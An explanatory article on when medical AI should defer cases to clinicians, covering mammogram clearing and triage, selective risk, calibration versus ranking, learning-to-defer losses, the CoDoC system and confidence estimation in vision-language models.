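# When medical AI should defer to clinicians, given that it misjudges its own reliability

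## What does it mean for a medical AI to defer to a clinician?

In medical artificial intelligence (AI), deferral means that a system decides some cases itself and leaves others to a clinician. In breast screening, for example, a woman with no symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and software gives the image a number that rises with the suspicion of cancer. If the number is low enough, the software reports the mammogram as normal. Otherwise, the image goes to a radiologist. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as low enough, because the number amounts to the software's estimate of its own reliability on that image, and such estimates are often wrong.

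Screening programmes have good reason to want something like this. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. In the British setting of *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a third reader makes the final decision, while in Germany a consensus conference does. Yet Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software, estimates that around 97% of mammograms are normal. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* adds that several countries lack enough experienced breast radiologists to sustain double reading.

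### Three arrangements under one name

"Deferral" and its near-synonyms (referral, triage, selective prediction) cover at least three arrangements, and an error falls on different people in each.

Clearing is the boldest of them, because the AI reports an exam as normal and no clinician reads it. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a version of it on German screening records. The model scores each exam from 0 to 1, with two cut-offs. The AI calls an exam normal if its score is below the lower cut-off. If the score is above the upper one, the AI raises a warning, which in practice would appear only if the radiologist had passed the exam as unsuspicious. Exams in between go to the radiologist without the AI's opinion.

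At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers, while a single radiologist found 87.2%. When the AI deferred to the radiologist on exams it was unsure about, the two together found 89.8%, with slightly fewer false alarms, and the AI correctly set aside 63.0% of exams as normal. A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger on the exams it is surest about, and the case for deferral depends on that possibility. These results call for some caution because Vara paid for the study and employed several of its authors, the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI verdict, and the data included only cancers that screening had found.

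Clearing has since moved from simulation to the market. In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for an AI that clears mammograms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes this as a first for breast screening. The US had already authorised an AI in 2018 that reads retinal images for diabetic eye disease with no clinician interpreting the result. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt its new mode immediately. If the AI clears a woman who has cancer, she bears the error, because nobody looks at her images and she may hear nothing more until her next screening round or her first symptom.

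In another arrangement, the AI determines how many radiologists read an exam. The main example is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, whose final results Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* says that exams at low or intermediate risk went to one reader and high-risk exams to two. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support. A radiologist read every mammogram, so a low risk score could not by itself clear a woman who had cancer. But if her exam got a low score, it had one reader when it would otherwise have had two, so there was no second reader to catch a mistake.

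An AI can also defer by withholding its advice from a clinician who decides the case either way. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, using patients with acute respiratory failure, who may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. The AI made a separate prediction for each condition. When a prediction seemed likely to mislead, the screen showed a message that the model was deferring, and the predictions for the other conditions stayed visible. So the AI deferred on individual diagnoses, and the clinician had to treat the patient whatever the screen showed.

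Jabbour and colleagues found that when an AI withheld its prediction, clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that needed treatment. This contradicts the assumption that withholding a prediction adds no errors because the clinician decides as if there were no AI. The patient's care therefore depends on how the clinician interprets the missing prediction. When the AI does give advice, the danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on the absence of advice, despite conflicting evidence.

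### Ten thousand mammograms

In an invented screening round, 10,000 women have mammograms and 60 of them have cancer. The prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, is therefore 0.6%. The AI gives each exam a score, which can be read as its estimate of the risk of cancer. The threshold, or operating point, is the score at which the system switches between deciding and deferring. The AI clears the 6,000 exams that fall below the threshold and defers the other 4,000 to radiologists.

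| | Exams | With cancer | Without cancer | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI | 6,000 | 1 | 5,999 | 0.17 |
| Read by radiologists | 4,000 | 59 | 3,941 | 14.75 |
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 9,940 | 6.0 |

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, here 60%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases: 1 in 6,000, or about 0.17 per 1,000. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) gives the general form, following work by El-Yaniv and Wiener from 2010. Let g(x) equal 1 if the system decides case x and 0 if it defers, and let L equal 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

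coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[L · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where E is the average over all cases. Raising the threshold in the example clears more exams and usually lets in more cancers per thousand. A plot of selective risk at every possible coverage is the risk–coverage curve, and the area under it is a common one-number summary (lower is better).

Some researchers prefer to measure errors as a share of all cases, including those the system deferred. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also reports this share, called "generalized risk", which is 1 in 10,000 in the example. A woman who has been cleared should care about the selective risk, but someone running the programme, who has to count missed cancers across everybody screened, may care more about the generalized risk.

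One cancer in 6,000 cleared exams is realistic in overall scale. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) covered 9,581 exams, with 68 screen-detected cancers. In the German data of *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged 262,055 exams as normal and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them. That is 0.17 per 1,000, about the same as one in 6,000. In Norway, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* reported 15 screen-detected cancers among 55,150 low-scoring exams, or 0.27 per 1,000.

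Those counts leave out cancers that the radiologists also missed. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, included cancers found within a year of a normal screen. They used an open-source model that estimates one-year cancer risk. At a threshold that cleared only 36% of exams, there were 1.2 cancers per 1,000 cleared exams, and 0.7 even when they counted only the cancers that radiologists had caught. So the example describes a good system, and the real figures that match it come from a lenient way of counting.

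Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is useless here. Software that labelled every mammogram normal without looking at one would be right 9,940 times in 10,000, an accuracy of 99.4%, yet it would miss all 60 cancers. If a cleared exam counts as "normal" and a deferred one as "suspicious", the example's AI is right 5,999 + 59 = 6,058 times, or 60.6%, which is almost 39 percentage points lower than the software that never looks.

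Accuracy on the cleared exams alone is not very informative. The AI is right on 99.98% of them, but clearing 6,000 exams at random would still be 99.4% accurate, even though it would miss about 36 cancers instead of one.

Clinical studies therefore split accuracy into two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test passes as normal. If being sent to a radiologist counts as being flagged, the AI in the example has a sensitivity of 59/60, or 98.3%, and a specificity of 5,999/9,940, or 60.4%.

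Each of the 59 cancers that reach a radiologist will be found at screening only if the radiologist recalls the woman, which means calling her back for further tests. Sometimes the radiologist will not. A missed cancer may surface later as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screen reported as normal. MASAI's definition, as The ASCO Post gives it, also includes cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

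How long researchers wait for such cancers to appear has a large effect on measured sensitivity. Leibig and colleagues, who counted only cancers that double reading had found, put a single radiologist's sensitivity at 87.2%. With 24 months of follow-up, the Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* put the first reader's at 63.7%. With 39 months, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported 43.7% in Britain. The countries and readers differ too, so follow-up probably does not explain the whole gap. Still, a sensitivity figure means very little without its follow-up period. The invented example avoids this problem by stipulating that the 60 cancers are all there are, which no real programme could know on the day of screening.

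### Calibration and ranking

The example also assumed that the AI gives its low scores to healthy women. Two properties of a score are relevant to this assumption, calibration and ranking, and people often confuse them. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers given a 90% chance of being right are right. Ranking is how well the score orders cases from most to least reliable, whatever its numerical values.

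The next table shows that the two can differ. The score is now the AI's stated chance that its answer is right. For example, if the AI puts the risk of cancer at 2% and answers "normal", that chance is 98%. Five cases are too few to measure a frequency, so each row stands for a thousand cases like it.

| Case | AI's answer | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Right | 0.98 | 0.80 |
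| 3 | Right | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Right | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Score A is badly calibrated, because it averages 0.97 and the AI is right only 80% of the time. But its ranking is perfect. With a threshold between 0.95 and 0.96, the AI decides four cases correctly and defers the one it would have got wrong. Score B is perfectly calibrated, because it is 0.80 for every case and the AI is right 80% of the time. But it is useless for deferral, because every threshold either keeps all five cases or defers all five.

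A hospital with enough past cases whose outcomes are known can repair Score A by counting the errors at each score and setting the threshold where errors begin. It can't repair Score B this way, because changing 0.80 to another number leaves the five cases tied. So self-knowledge, meaning how well a model's score separates its right answers from its wrong ones, is mostly a matter of ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reaches a similar view from theory, concluding that mis-ranking drives the gap between a real system and an ideal one that defers its own errors first. The paper also suggests testing the ranking by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts them clearly better than the uncertainty implied by the first model's own probabilities, the ranking is poor. If no such predictor can, the system is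 already close to the ideal at every coverage.

Calibration still matters when someone takes the AI's confidence scores at face value. Under a rule of "decide if at least 90% sure", the AI would decide all five cases using Score A and get one wrong, whereas using Score B it would send all five to the clinician. Taking scores at face value is especially misleading for rare diseases. Calling an exam normal with 95% confidence implies a 5% risk of cancer, which is about eight times the average woman's risk in the example.

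Poor calibration can also distort a ranking that combines scores from different sources. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) used a separate calibration setting for each of its five rounds of testing on cervical smears, and the risk–coverage result for the pooled predictions could differ appreciably from the average of the five. Two hospitals whose scores were on different scales would presumably have the same problem if they used a shared threshold.

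### What the designer has to know

Even if the ranking is good, the one missed cancer is not enough to decide whether the AI should clear those 6,000 exams. The designer needs to know how often the AI errs at the chosen threshold, with enough follow-up to catch the interval cancers, and how often clinicians err on the same cases. An average over all cases is a poor substitute.

In Bernstein and colleagues' data, at a threshold where the AI would have cleared 75% of 114,229 mammograms, the cleared exams included 223 cancers. Radiologists reading all the exams as usual had caught 141 of these and missed 82, so clearing the exams would have lost 141 cancers rather than 223. The radiologists caught 83% of cancers across the whole dataset, 90% among the exams the AI would have passed to them, and 63% among those it would have cleared. Clearing would also have spared 5,803 women without cancer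 from being recalled.

Each deferred case also uses a clinician's time and attention, and their value depends on what else the clinician would do with them. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reader study in which a mammogram took just under two and a half minutes to read. At that pace (routine screening may well be faster), 6,000 exams would take one radiologist nearly 250 hours, and double reading would take twice that. If the radiologists would otherwise be idle, the value of that time is close to zero and they may as well read all 10,000 exams. The value is high if the hours are taken from a clinic where women already recalled are waiting for a biopsy, partly because a cancer may be diagnosed late as a result.

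## How does a system learn which cases to hand over?

The oldest rule for handing over a case does not depend on who receives it. In 1970, C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between a machine's errors and its refusals to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a version in which every refusal carries a fixed penalty c and every wrong answer a penalty of 1. If the system's chance of being right about a case is p, its average penalty is 1 − p for deciding and c for deferring, so it should defer whenever 1 − p is greater than c. With c at 0.1, it decides the cases it is at least 90% sure of and defers the rest.

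A fixed cost makes sense if the clinician is equally reliable on every case, because c can then include the clinician's error rate. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved this in *Predict Responsibly* and proposed "learning to defer" for the more usual situation where clinicians are better at some cases than others. In their example, a model that is poor at spotting melanoma without pigment will hand over every case where it might be present. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

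The invented screening round shows how much this can matter. Suppose that among 1,000 of the 4,000 mammograms the AI deferred, half show very dense tissue and half show scars from earlier surgery. A missed cancer and a false alarm each count as one error.

| | Exams | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if a radiologist decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tissue | 500 | 100 (20%) | 150 (30%) |
| Surgical scars | 500 | 75 (15%) | 25 (5%) |

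If c is below 0.15, Chow's rule defers all 1,000 exams, and the radiologist makes 175 errors. If c is above 0.20, the AI decides them all and also makes 175. Between those values, the AI decides the scar exams and defers the dense-tissue ones, which gives 225 errors, the worst result of any arrangement. The best arrangement has the AI decide the dense-tissue exams and the radiologist read the scar exams, for 125 errors. No value of c produces it, because Chow's rule always defers the cases where the AI errs most often first. The rule fails here even though the AI's estimates of its own error rates are perfect, because it doesn't take the radiologist's error rates into account.

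### Comparing two chances of being right

Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with the clinician's own expected error. The system has a classifier h, which gives an answer h(x) for case x, and a rejector r, which equals 1 if the case goes to the clinician and 0 if the system decides. (So r is 1 − g in the notation used for coverage.) Let y be the truth and m the clinician's answer. Training looks for the h and r that minimise

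L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. A case adds an error only if whoever decided it was wrong.

The best rule comes from taking one case at a time. If the system decides, it should give the most probable diagnosis, and its chance of error is 1 minus the probability of that diagnosis. If it defers, the chance of error is the clinician's. Mozannar and Sontag show that the loss is smallest if the system defers exactly when

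P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x)

where the maximum runs over the possible diagnoses k. In words, the system defers when the clinician is at least as likely to be right about a case like this one. It should therefore defer a case it is 95% sure of if the clinician would be right 99% of the time, and keep a case it is only 60% sure of if the clinician would be right 55% of the time. A charge for the clinician's time fits in easily: with a charge of c(x), the clinician's chance of being right has to be higher by at least c(x).

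The clinician may also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history. This is a good reason to defer, but it makes the decision harder, because the rejector has to predict when that information will help without having access to it.

Calibration matters more here than for a single score, where moving the threshold could make up for poor calibration. The optimal rule compares two probabilities for each case. If one is inflated more for some kinds of case than for others, no single adjustment will correct the comparison.

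### Training with a stand-in for the real objective

The objective above is hard to minimise because it counts errors. Neural networks learn by adjusting their parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. But a slight adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the error count stays the same and there is no direction to follow. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. A surrogate is "consistent" if minimising it would lead to the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

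Madras and colleagues trained their system on a blend of the model's loss and the decision-maker's loss, weighted by the probability of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a version of this loss for more than two classes is not consistent. When they used it to train a system on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the classifier always appeared to be the better choice. Models often misjudge their reliability in this way, because performance on training images is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

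Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more diagnosis. For a mammogram, the network would have three outputs, "normal", "cancer" and "defer", which are positive and add up to 1. Write q for these outputs. The loss on one training case is

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

If the radiologist was right about the case, training pushes up both the true diagnosis and "defer". If the radiologist was wrong, it pushes up only the true diagnosis. With enough data the outputs settle at

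q(k) = P(y = k | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x))

q(defer) = P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x))

The denominators are the same, so the choice with the largest output is the best one. Suppose a mammogram has an 80% chance of being normal and the radiologist has a 90% chance of being right about it. The outputs are 0.42 for "normal", 0.11 for "cancer" and 0.47 for "defer", so the system hands the case to the radiologist.

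This was the first consistent surrogate for problems with more than two classes. It also trains the classifier and rejector together, so a small model can specialize in the cases that the expert handles less well. The advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the combined system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a system that trained two separate models and compared their confidence.

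The medical test used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. Mozannar and Sontag measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Depending on the finding, their method's best area was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the best from comparing separate confidence scores. However, the radiologist was simulated and, in this comparison, was always right if the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. So the rejector mainly had to learn to detect support devices. Real radiologists' errors seem unlikely to follow such a visible marker.

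The shared denominator can also produce impossible probabilities. The radiologist's actual chance of being right is calculated as q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)). In the mammogram example this is 0.47/0.53, or about 0.9, as it should be. But nothing in training keeps q(defer) below one half, and an output of 0.6 would imply a 150% chance. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such impossible values for 39.4% of test images in a simulation on CIFAR-10. They instead trained a separate yes-or-no output for each class and another for whether the expert is right. This reduced the average gap between the stated and the actual chance that the expert was right from 7.6% (after capping the impossible values at 1) to 3.0%.

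In a repeat of the comparison on 10,015 images of skin lesions, the one-vs-all system again estimated the expert's errors much more accurately, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. The expert was again artificial, this time a neural network that also received details about the patient and was right 74% of the time. A hospital that wants to take clinicians' time into account needs probabilities it can trust, because it has to weigh the gain from deferring against the time deferring would take.

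### Keeping the diagnostic model fixed

Training a classifier and rejector together is often impossible in medicine, where the diagnostic model may be a proprietary product that a hospital can't alter. Two-stage methods leave that model as it is and train only the rejector. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Mao and colleagues published in 2023, which treats the fixed model as one expert among several. For each training case, the loss pushes up the rejector's score for every expert that was right, so the rejector learns to send each case to the expert most likely to be right about it.

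Two-stage training also has a theoretical advantage. Consistency assumes a model that can represent any rule, but real models are more limited. Training a limited model on a consistent surrogate could miss a classifier and rejector that together make no errors, even if the model can represent them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) finds this weakness in the losses that extend Mozannar and Sontag's approach, even with only one expert. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves that two-stage losses avoid it if the cost of consulting each expert is constant.

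Work on surrogates in 2026 is partly about what goes wrong as experts are added. With a loss like Mozannar and Sontag's, an image that 32 experts all get right contributes 33 terms, and only one of them concerns the diagnosis. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. The system's accuracy fell from 81.5% with 8 experts to 71.2% with 32, while a classifier with no experts reached about 91%. Their alternative estimates the diagnosis with one set of outputs and each expert's chance of being right with a separate output, and its accuracy stayed at about 92% as experts were added.

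The choice of loss mattered much less when the answers came from real people. On CIFAR-10H, which records human labels for the same kind of photograph, the new method was right 96.2% of the time and the alternatives were right between 94.6% and 96.0% of the time. Montreuil and colleagues kept most of the network fixed in that test, which probably narrowed the differences.

A rejector can also hand over parts of a single image. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software that outlines organs or lesions. For each pixel, the system chooses between its own outline and an expert's, so a clinician would need to correct only the doubtful parts of a boundary. The tests used artificial expert outlines and ones that clinicians had drawn beforehand.

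### CoDoC

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google applied deferral with a fixed model to real screening records. Their system, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), works without access to the images. For each past case, it needs the diagnostic AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, which a biopsy or other follow-up establishes.

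CoDoC starts with an ordinary operating point for the AI, where scores above it mean "suspicious" and scores below it mean "normal". It then estimates, at each score, whether the clinician or the AI has done better. Below the operating point, the AI misses every cancer, so deferring gains the cancers that the clinician finds but adds the clinician's false alarms. Above it, the AI flags every exam, so deferring avoids some false alarms but loses any cancer that the clinician misses.

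The next table shows this calculation for an invented past round, again with 10,000 women and 60 cancers. The AI's operating point lies between the second and third rows. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in sensitivity and specificity if the radiologist, rather than the AI, reads the cases in that row's score band.

| Scores | Exams | Cancers | AI's answer | Cancers the radiologist found | Radiologist's false alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
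|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 6,000 | 1 | Normal | 0 | 60 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Low to middling | 3,500 | 14 | Normal | 9 | 130 | +15.0 | −1.3 |
| Middling to high | 400 | 15 | Suspicious | 14 | 60 | −1.7 | +3.3 |
| Highest | 100 | 30 | Suspicious | 27 | 30 | −5.0 | +0.4 |

If sensitivity and specificity have equal weight, the radiologist should read the two middle bands and the AI should decide the lowest and highest. Together they find 53 of the 60 cancers, with 260 false alarms. The radiologist alone finds 50 with 280 false alarms, and the AI alone finds 45 with 455. CoDoC lets the user choose the weights. A programme for which missed cancers matter more than false alarms would give sensitivity more weight, which could change who reads which band.

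The table also shows that a single cancer can change the estimate. If the radiologist had found the one cancer in the lowest band, deferring there would have raised sensitivity by 1.7 points and lowered specificity by 0.6, and 6,000 more exams would have gone to the radiologist. If the radiologist had missed one more cancer in the third band, that band would have gone to the AI.

CoDoC reduces this kind of noise by spreading each past case over the neighbouring scores instead of sorting cases into separate bands. This technique, called kernel density estimation, produces a smooth curve of the clinician's advantage, and the system defers wherever the curve is above zero. A separate set of cases determines how much smoothing to apply. Leibig and colleagues had instead searched directly for the best pair of cut-offs, but with small datasets many pairs perform equally well on the tuning cases.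 Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two approaches gave almost identical results with plenty of tuning data, and that smoothing did better when data were scarce.

CoDoC's developers tested it on records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. They report that, compared with double reading, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, detected at least as many cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%, from 2.1 reads per exam to 0.7. The 25% is a little hard to reconcile with the reported specificities, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, which imply a cut of about a fifth. Either way, the reduction in reading is much larger than the gain in accuracy. With a different setting, CoDoC detected 71.0% of cancers, against 67.6% for double reading, but had more false alarms.

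CoDoC was tested on 7,074 exams from New York with an AI from another company or laboratory instead of Google's. It matched the single radiologist's sensitivity and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer reads. Its tuning data included only 26 cancers.

The tuberculosis results are at least as informative, because they include failures. Five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists had read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka to decide who needed a sputum test. CoDoC improved the specificity of three of the systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but didn't improve on the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral bands and tune on the test cases themselves, and there was still almost nothing to gain. If the AI does at least as well as the radiologist at every score, the score can't identify any cases worth handing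 over. The radiologists may still have been better on some X-rays, but finding those would take information beyond the score. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

All of these results come from retrospective simulations. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the research as purely theoretical and say that none of it took place in clinics. When CoDoC deferred a case, the researchers looked up the opinion a clinician had recorded earlier, without AI. They therefore had to assume that clinicians would read a deferred case just as they had read it among their ordinary cases. Google funded the study and employed most of its authors.

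### Chest X-rays with recorded readings

CoDoC's rejector receives only one number. A rejector that also receives the image, or at least the question about it, should be able to do better. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested this in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, using Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. A fixed AI model had also given its own answers for 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. Radiologists with AI guidance were right 92.3% of the time, the AI alone 92.0% and radiologists alone 91.9%.

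Classic deferral, in which the rejector sends each case to either the AI or an unaided reader, was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues then added a third option, deferring to a reader who also sees the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred.

The rejector achieved this large gain by learning which reader was better at which finding. It also reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding, so it had to treat all 324 X-rays alike whenever the question was about, say, fractures. Such a rejector is equivalent to a table with 14 rows that lists the best reader for each finding. Adding the AI's output made no difference, and adding general features of the image reduced accuracy to 93.1%, so there is no sign that the best rejector learned to tell a hard X-ray from an easy one. A hospital with good records of past errors could write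 down the same rule without any machine learning.

This makes the failure of classic deferral harder to interpret. The AI and the unaided readers had different strengths, with the AI furthest ahead on fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and fractures. A table that chose the better of the two for each finding should therefore have produced at least some gain. Sun and colleagues suspect that the rejector overfitted, learning chance patterns in a small dataset. The score of 92.0% is also exactly what a rejector would get by never deferring. The result is therefore weak evidence that classic deferral can't work on such X-rays.

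Sun and colleagues also pooled several radiologists' answers to create the "reader" in this study. Different combinations of radiologists, up to ten in all, had read different X-rays, and there were too few images to train a rejector for each radiologist. When a hospital defers a case at night, the case goes to whichever radiologist is on duty, whose strengths may not match the pool's. As in screening, plain accuracy is also a poor guide to rare findings here, and a rejector trained on it may send cases to a reader who hardly ever reports them.

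The ordering was the same on two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, where deferral with guidance reached 98.8% and 96.9%. Classic deferral did beat every individual reader there, with 95.0% and 95.3%. But these collections had no readings with AI assistance, so Sun and colleagues simulated the guided readers and the AI by changing correct answers to wrong ones at a rate that depended on the finding. A rejector that learns one rule per finding is bound to do well on such data.

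On Collab-CXR, the rejector trained with a formal surrogate loss did worse than one that simply predicted whether each reader would be right (best accuracy 94.4%, against 97.5%). This kind of loss comes with a consistency guarantee, but the guarantee assumes unlimited data, and the dataset has only 324 X-rays. The simpler approach resembles the separate estimates that Montreuil and colleagues recommend, so the result seems to match the theory.

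### Where the clinicians' errors come from

Every method here that compares the model with a clinician needs past cases for which the true diagnosis is known and the clinician's opinion was recorded. The useful cases are mostly those that the model or the clinician got wrong, and these are scarce in screening. Leibig and colleagues reported 87% sensitivity for a single radiologist, who at that rate would miss about 8 of the 60 cancers in the invented round. A programme would need about 770 cancers, or nearly 130,000 mammograms, to collect 100 misses. It would then have to divide those misses among the different scores, and among kinds of image or patient if the rejector also uses those.

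Dvijotham and Cemgil say that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred examples. That may be enough if many of them show disease, but 300 ordinary screening mammograms would contain only about two cancers. CoDoC needs so few examples partly because it uses only the AI's score, which is also why it didn't help the two best tuberculosis systems. A rejector that uses the image has more to learn, so it needs more examples of clinicians' errors.

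Systems can be trained with fewer expert answers. Standard training with several experts requires an answer from every expert on every case. DeSalvo and colleagues ask at most one expert per case and choose the cases where the answer is most likely to change the rejector. In their experiments, this matched the usual accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 photographs, so they trained a model to predict when people err and used its predictions to fill in the missing answers for 50,000 more. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% for one that compared separate confidence scores. However, the correct label for a photograph of a cat or horse is available at once, while it can take years to find out whether a mammogram that everyone called normal really was.

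Pooling data from several clinicians is another way to collect enough errors for training. Madras and colleagues argued that people tend to make similar mistakes, so a rejector trained on some decision-makers might work for others. CoDoC's results offer some support. In the UK data, it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose opinions it had not been tuned on. But those readers worked in one national programme with shared standards, and no one can tell from past opinions how tired the next reader will be or who will replace them.

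Using the system also reduces the data available for checking it. Once an AI clears the lowest-scoring mammograms, radiologists stop reading them, so routine records no longer show what a radiologist would have found. The programme would have to keep sending some of those exams to radiologists to find out whether the AI should still be clearing them.

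## How well do medical models know when they are wrong?

A rule that compares the clinician's chance of being right with the model's needs an estimate of each. The estimate for the clinician comes from past readings. The estimate for the model has to come from the model itself, on a case whose true diagnosis nobody knows yet. There are four common ways to get it.

### Where a confidence score comes from

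The confidence measure that takes the least computation is the output probability. An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the largest one serves as its confidence. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its confidence is usually measured by the average log-probability of the tokens. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that the probability of a piece of text is not the probability of the diagnosis it expresses. "Enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" mean the same thing, but the model splits probability between them.

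Another approach measures disagreement. A developer can train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs, or ask one language model the same question many times. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, collected 20 answers to each question and grouped the ones that meant the same. If 17 of the 20 are "pneumonia", the confidence is 85%. The weakness is that a model that makes the same mistake 20 times gets a confidence of 100%.

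A trained error predictor is a second, smaller model that learns from cases where the first model's answer is marked right or wrong. It often takes the first model's internal activity as input, in which case researchers call it a probe.

Finally, the prompt can include a request for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, and it is the only score a clinician is likely to see. But the model generates this score as text, like the rest of its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the score follows the model's commitment to its answer, while token probabilities follow correctness.

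*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared nine estimators on five open-weight vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Hospitals can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. The measure of ranking was again the area under the ROC curve, here the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one (0.5 is chance). The best estimator reached only 0.63 to 0.70, depending on the set of questions. No estimator was best on every set, but one of the simplest, based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens, was always within 0.04 of the best.

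The probes were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on questions about everyday photographs. Retraining them on medical questions improved the ranking, but a classifier given only the text of the question, without the image, achieved much of the same improvement. Much of what a probe learns may therefore be which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Sun and colleagues' rejector, which needed only the name of the finding, seems to have learned something similar. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also replaced the medical images with unrelated photographs. On one of the three question sets, no trained probe lowered its confidence when the model gave the same answer despite the swap.

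### What recalibration can and can't repair

Open vision-language models are overconfident on medical images. Byun and colleagues tested eight of them, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and found that each model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, was right 65.1% of the time but had an average confidence of 95.4%. Using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt did not reliably improve calibration.

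The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy is easy to fix with some labelled cases. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a curve that converts each raw confidence into how often answers with that confidence are right. On open-ended questions, it cut the average gap from 41.9 points to 4.2. But it didn't change the area under the ROC curve, which for Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence was 0.710 both before and after.

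Recalibrating a model's confidence with a curve that always rises does not change how its answers rank. Suppose a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.97 and a right one has 0.93, and the curve converts these to 0.70 and 0.62. The wrong answer still ranks higher, so any threshold that accepts the right answer also accepts the wrong one. Recalibration changes the threshold needed to reach a given coverage (the share of cases the system decides itself), but at that coverage the system decides the same cases and makes the same errors.

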